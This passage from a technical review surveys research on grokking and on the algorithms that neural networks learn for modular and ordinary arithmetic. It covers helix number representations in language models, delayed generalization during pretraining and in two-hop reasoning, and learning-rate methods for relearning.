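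The clock formula also explained only 57% of the variation with ordinary backpropagation, and 42% when the researchers gave every first-layer neuron an equally large gradient. Even so, the fitted formula alone classified every unseen pair correctly under both training rules. The logits of two networks trained with backpropagation from different starting weights had a correlation of only 0.45, about the same as for networks trained with different rules. Two runs of the same rule would therefore count as different algorithms if the standard were matching logits.

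Sager and colleagues found larger differences in how many neurons the networks used. Based on the size of their outgoing weights, networks trained with ordinary backpropagation used the equivalent of 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer. Equal gradients raised this to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The more distributed networks were more robust when the researchers deleted random neurons, but the concentrated ones adapted about twice as fast to modular subtraction. Networks that share an algorithm can therefore differ in how well they tolerate damage and how quickly they adapt to a new task.

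### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about other groups. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on permutations used matrix multiplication, and proposed in 2023 that this is a general method for any group, with the clock as a special case. The networks shared this method but learned different matrix representations from run to run.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that they found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication. The paper cites this as support for its own scheme and conjectures that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. Its own experiments cover only modular addition, the simplest case, and it relies on Stander's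 work for permutations.

McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure*, have since extended the scheme to groups whose elements are lists of numbers added separately modulo a prime p. They report that networks learn a multidimensional version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. These groups are still close to modular addition, because the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so the results provide little evidence about permutations.

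The two descriptions, multiplying matrices and testing membership in cosets, partly overlap. Any function on a finite group, including one that marks the members of a coset, is a weighted sum of entries from matrix representations, so finding such entries in a network's weights can't show which of the two the network does. The same problem arises with the clock and pizza algorithms, which start from the same circles and differ only in the operation that follows.

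## What carries over to larger models and other tasks

Either the algorithms that the small networks learned or their delay in generalization could carry over without the other. A language model might add numbers by representing them on circles without having generalized late, or it might generalize late on a task whose algorithm nobody knows.

### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in three models trained on general text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have six to eight billion weights. The models added two numbers from 0 to 99, without wraparound, and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 problems right, respectively.

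A transformer keeps a vector for each symbol it reads, called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. In GPT-J, the hidden state for a number a approximately follows a line and four circles:

h(a) ≈ C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model, and the period T is the number of steps in a full turn. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalized helix.

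These periods suit decimal numbers. For 47 + 38, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the circle with period 100 gives 85. Neighbouring answers are 36° apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, so the period-10 circle helps to separate 85 from 84 and 86. Only the line can separate 85 from 185, because they differ by 100, which is a multiple of all four periods.

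To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced hidden states while it was running. For example, they might give it 12 + 38, replace the hidden state for 12 with the helix's approximation of the hidden state for 47, and measure how much the logit for 85 rises. For comparison, they inserted the true hidden state for 47, and an approximation from its first nine principal components, which has as many dimensions as the helix. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer.

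| Task | True hidden state | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the true hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. On three of the other tasks, the principal components recovered more of the effect than the helix did, so the models probably also represent numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

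The researchers then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The feed-forward parts of layers 14–18, which correspond to the ReLU layer in the small transformers, build a helix for a + b, and those of layers 19–27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' preactivations with waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values.

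Interventions provide strong evidence that these models represent numbers and their sums as angles, but the evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, and they only conjecture that it multiplies coordinates. The neurons in layers 14–18 respond mainly to separate waves in a and b, as do the simple neurons behind the pizza's disc and the torus. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. A model that processes numbers one digit at a time would need extra steps.

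Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models in 2024 and reached a rival conclusion, that they add with a collection of heuristics, each carried out by particular neurons, rather than a single algorithm. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could count as a heuristic or as one reading of the circle with period 10. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in their philosophical review, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that compact general mechanisms and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model. GPT-J's errors on a fifth of the problems fit such a mixture better than an exact clock.

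These findings don't address the delay in grokking. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined models that had already been trained, so their results don't show whether the helix formed early or late in training.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

The clock also carries over to modular multiplication. Earlier researchers missed it because networks trained on multiplication seemed to use all frequencies at once, without the few sharp peaks that addition produces. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this to the order in which those researchers had listed the numbers.

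Modulo 113, every nonzero number is a power of 3, and the exponent is called the number's discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 112, as in the earlier example with powers of 2. Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication with the settings Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. It fitted its training data within about 500 passes and generalized between passes 9,000 and 14,000.

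With the numbers in their usual order, the embeddings had no clear frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at one frequency. The pattern appeared again for ten primes from 59 to 113, and in about 80% of random starts for p = 113.

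Apart from its labels, the task is the same as addition modulo 112, so this result is less surprising than it may look. The practical lesson is that a simple mechanism can look like noise to researchers who use the wrong coordinates. Nguyen doesn't establish how the network combines its inputs, because waves in the sum of the exponents appear in both the clock and pizza algorithms, and the paper reports no interventions.

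Because 112 is not prime, several numbers share each point on some of the circles. Exponents that differ by 56 coincide at frequencies 2, 8 and 56, and only frequency 47 separates them. Each point on three of the four circles therefore represents an exact coset.

### Two vocabularies for the same numbers

Language models learn many languages at once and often transfer skills between them. Riemenschneider and Frank built a small version of this. Their transformer learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two "languages", each with its own symbols for the numbers, and nothing in the training data linked the two.

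With addition alone, the hidden states for the answers in the two languages lay in almost the same eight-dimensional subspace. Their overlap was 0.94, compared with about 0.21 for unrelated subspaces. Removing one language's subspace cut accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points. But the two languages represented answers differently within that subspace. When the researchers gave the network a sum in one language and read the answer with the other's symbols, it was right 1.1% of the time, against 0.9% by chance.

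The symmetry of addition explains this. The 12,656 relabellings mentioned earlier leave every sum correct, so the two languages need not place the same number in the same direction. Other operations permit fewer relabellings. With subtraction, zero must keep its label, because a − a = 0 for every a. When addition is combined with taking the larger of two numbers, every number must keep its label.

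Riemenschneider and Frank trained a classifier to recognize a particular answer, either 0 or 1, in one language and then tested it in the other.

| Operations learned | Zero read correctly across languages | Other answers read correctly | Transfer for "the answer is 0" | Transfer for "the answer is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.6% | 1.1% | 49% | 49% |
| Subtraction | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 49% |
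| Addition and subtraction | 65.8% | 0.6% | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger number | 27.3% | 12.3% | 78% | 77% |

Chance is 50% for the last two columns. Learning addition twice, as two separately marked tasks, made almost no difference, so the type of operation matters more than the amount of training.

The researchers suggest that relations between things in the world help real multilingual models match words across languages. Their experiment shows that this can happen, but real text also contains translated passages and words shared between languages, which may matter more.

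### The expected delay in language models

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues conjectured that grokking is easiest to see where a network must learn a good representation from scratch. Language seemed a likely case because word embeddings matter so much there, but they had not seen clear grokking in large language models. This was possibly because the best representation of language is much messier than a circle or a line. Pretraining (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text) might also mean that a model doesn't have to learn its representations from scratch for each later task. Michaud also doubted that constraining the weight norm would help such models.

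Experiments on small networks give the second reason some support. Xu and colleagues trained a small, weak model until it did somewhat better than chance, then copied its embeddings into a larger network, which generalized without delay. Pretraining may do something similar for later tasks. But the second reason can't explain a lack of grokking during pretraining itself, when the model starts from scratch.

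A late rise in test accuracy is also not enough to identify grokking. Chou and colleagues re-examined the MIT group's handwritten-digit experiment and concluded that its delay has a different cause from the delay in modular addition. In the digit experiment, the unusual training settings first made the internal features worse, and the features partly recovered as test accuracy later rose, whereas in modular addition they improve from early in training.

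### Delays during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion weights. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss fell below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they lightly fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, then tested its accuracy on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, common sense and chemistry. They then matched groups of training texts with groups of similar benchmark questions.

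The researchers found that the model generalized at different times for different texts, which they call "local grokking". The loss on each text stabilized at a different time, and the model generalized to the matched questions later, with longer delays for texts it memorized later. With ten checkpoints, they could place each change only to within about a tenth of the training run.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, similar texts began to take more similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.93 or more, much more consistently than the loss did. This is suggestive, but there were at most ten checkpoints, and the researchers used only those from after accuracy had begun to rise steadily.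 Any quantity that changed steadily over the same period would also correlate strongly with accuracy.

It is doubtful whether this is grokking. Power and colleagues compared training and test examples of one task, while Li and colleagues compared text prediction with benchmark questions, which may be harder. OLMoE also trained on most of its data about once, so the loss on a text could level off before the model had trained on that text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call this generalization.

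Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections. The fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the gains come from pretraining, and the study had no held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They tried to supply such examples with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text. They measured the delay as the number of steps between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed ones.

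The researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps. In the 60-million-weight model, the delays ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five grammatical patterns. Random splits of the same sizes seldom produced delays as long.

These delays are all shorter than the 1,000 steps that the MIT group required for grokking, although that group used a 90% threshold. The five patterns were chosen from 67 partly because they showed a significant delay, and a sixth that was otherwise suitable showed none. Exposed phrases probably contain more common words, which could make them easier at any stage, and random splits don't control for that. An unexposed pair isn't necessarily new to the model either, because other phrases in the training data may follow the same rule.

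The internal changes also differed. In the MIT transformer, the effective dimension of the embeddings fell sharply after generalization. Muckatira and colleagues applied a similar formula to the differences between hidden states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the value it gave rose. They call their finding an analogue of grokking, which seems accurate.

### Delays in multi-step reasoning

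The closest match to grokking in modular arithmetic comes from questions that combine two facts. If a model has learned that Anna's mother is Clara and that Clara was born in Rome, it should be able to give the birthplace of Anna's mother. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and the question is whether a model can do it without writing down the intermediate step.

These experiments can use the original definition of the delay. Researchers train a transformer on a fixed set of facts and some of their combinations, continue long after it has fitted them, and test it on the other combinations. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which this training led to generalization, but only to new questions of the same kind as those in training. The models still had difficulty combining facts that had never appeared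 in two-hop examples.

This differs from modular addition, where a network that groks usually gets the whole table right. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) likewise found that facts learned separately do not transfer easily to questions that combine them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the successes to the model representing the linking entity (Clara, in the example) the same way in both roles. When the model fails, its upper layers have specialized in converting representations and can't carry out the second step. A looped design, which reuses layers, helped align the representations and made generalization more reliable.

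The amount of data also matters. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) moved the experiment from artificial facts to questions based on Wikipedia. The original data had too few combined facts for each single fact, so the researchers added more, and grokking appeared once the ratio passed a threshold. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained models on chains of two, three and four facts. The data required grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers required grew linearly. Teaching short chains first reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. Delayed generalization is therefore an unpromising way to get models to reason internally through long chains, though a model that writes out its steps can avoid the problem.

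### Relearning when the data change

Some researchers have drawn on grokking to develop training methods. In primacy bias, the data a network trains on first permanently harms its performance on a later task. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, conjectured that grokking and overcoming primacy bias both require a network to replace its old features. These features come from random initialization and memorization in grokking, and from the earlier data in primacy bias.

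Their method controls the effective learning rate, the size of each step relative to the size of the weights. For optimizers such as Adam this is approximately the learning rate divided by the weight norm. If the norm grows, the same step changes the network less. Lyle and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights to keep the norm fixed and raised the learning rate again whenever the network needed new features. They tested this on three kinds of task:

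- **Modular addition.** A transformer trained on 20% of the table modulo 117 with too low a learning rate to grok. Raising the rate to 0.01 made it generalize, even after several hundred thousand steps, while raising it to 0.001 did not.
- **Photographs.** Image classifiers trained for 70 passes on 10%, 50% or all of the CIFAR-10 collection, then for 70 more on all of it. With the method, they reached the same final accuracy whatever the size of the first set. Without control of the norm, early training on a small set left a lasting deficit.
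- **Atari games.** Results were mixed. When the agents updated their networks rarely, the method ended at about the same scores as a single gradual decrease in the learning rate. With frequent updates it raised scores in several games but was unstable in others. Stopping the increases after 40 million frames gave large and consistent gains.

The experiments show that the method is useful, but problems that respond to the same method may still have different causes. The best evidence for the conjecture is that the classifiers' internal features changed more when the researchers controlled the norm, even though the steps were of similar size.

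The effective learning rate explains only part of the norm's influence on grokking. In Truong's experiments, raising the norm by 15% reduced the relative step by only 13%, too little to explain why grokking took roughly three times as long. The norm's effect also depends on architecture. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, holding the norm fixed prevented generalization until they also applied weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters.

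### Toy conditions and large-scale training

Four conditions made the toy results possible, and large-scale training shares them only in part.

| Condition | Toy experiments | Large-scale pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Complete table | Yes | Only for small tasks within the text, such as adding two-digit numbers |
| Known rule | Yes | For arithmetic, partly for grammar, and rarely otherwise |
| Repeated passes over little data | Often thousands | About one pass over a very large collection |
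| One task | Usually | No |

The first two conditions matter most for finding algorithms. Kantamneni and Tegmark could test a language model on all 10,000 sums and knew which waves to look for, so they had the toy conditions inside a large model. Few other abilities allow this. Even knowing the rule may not be enough to find the algorithm, as the history of modular multiplication shows.

Repeated passes over the same data matter most for the delay. Nguyen's transformer went through its 3,763 training examples 40,000 times, so it could fit them perfectly while failing on everything else. In a single pass over a text collection, each batch is new to the model, so the loss on it already measures generalization to similar text. The original kind of delay can then arise only for material that the collection repeats, such as common phrases and facts. Later training on smaller datasets is closer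 to the toy conditions, but the model starts with representations it has already learned.

Training on many tasks at once makes any delay harder to see. In the grammar study, the overall training loss fell smoothly while different grammatical patterns improved at different times. A sudden change in one skill may not be visible in an average over many skills, so researchers have to choose a skill in advance and measure it separately.
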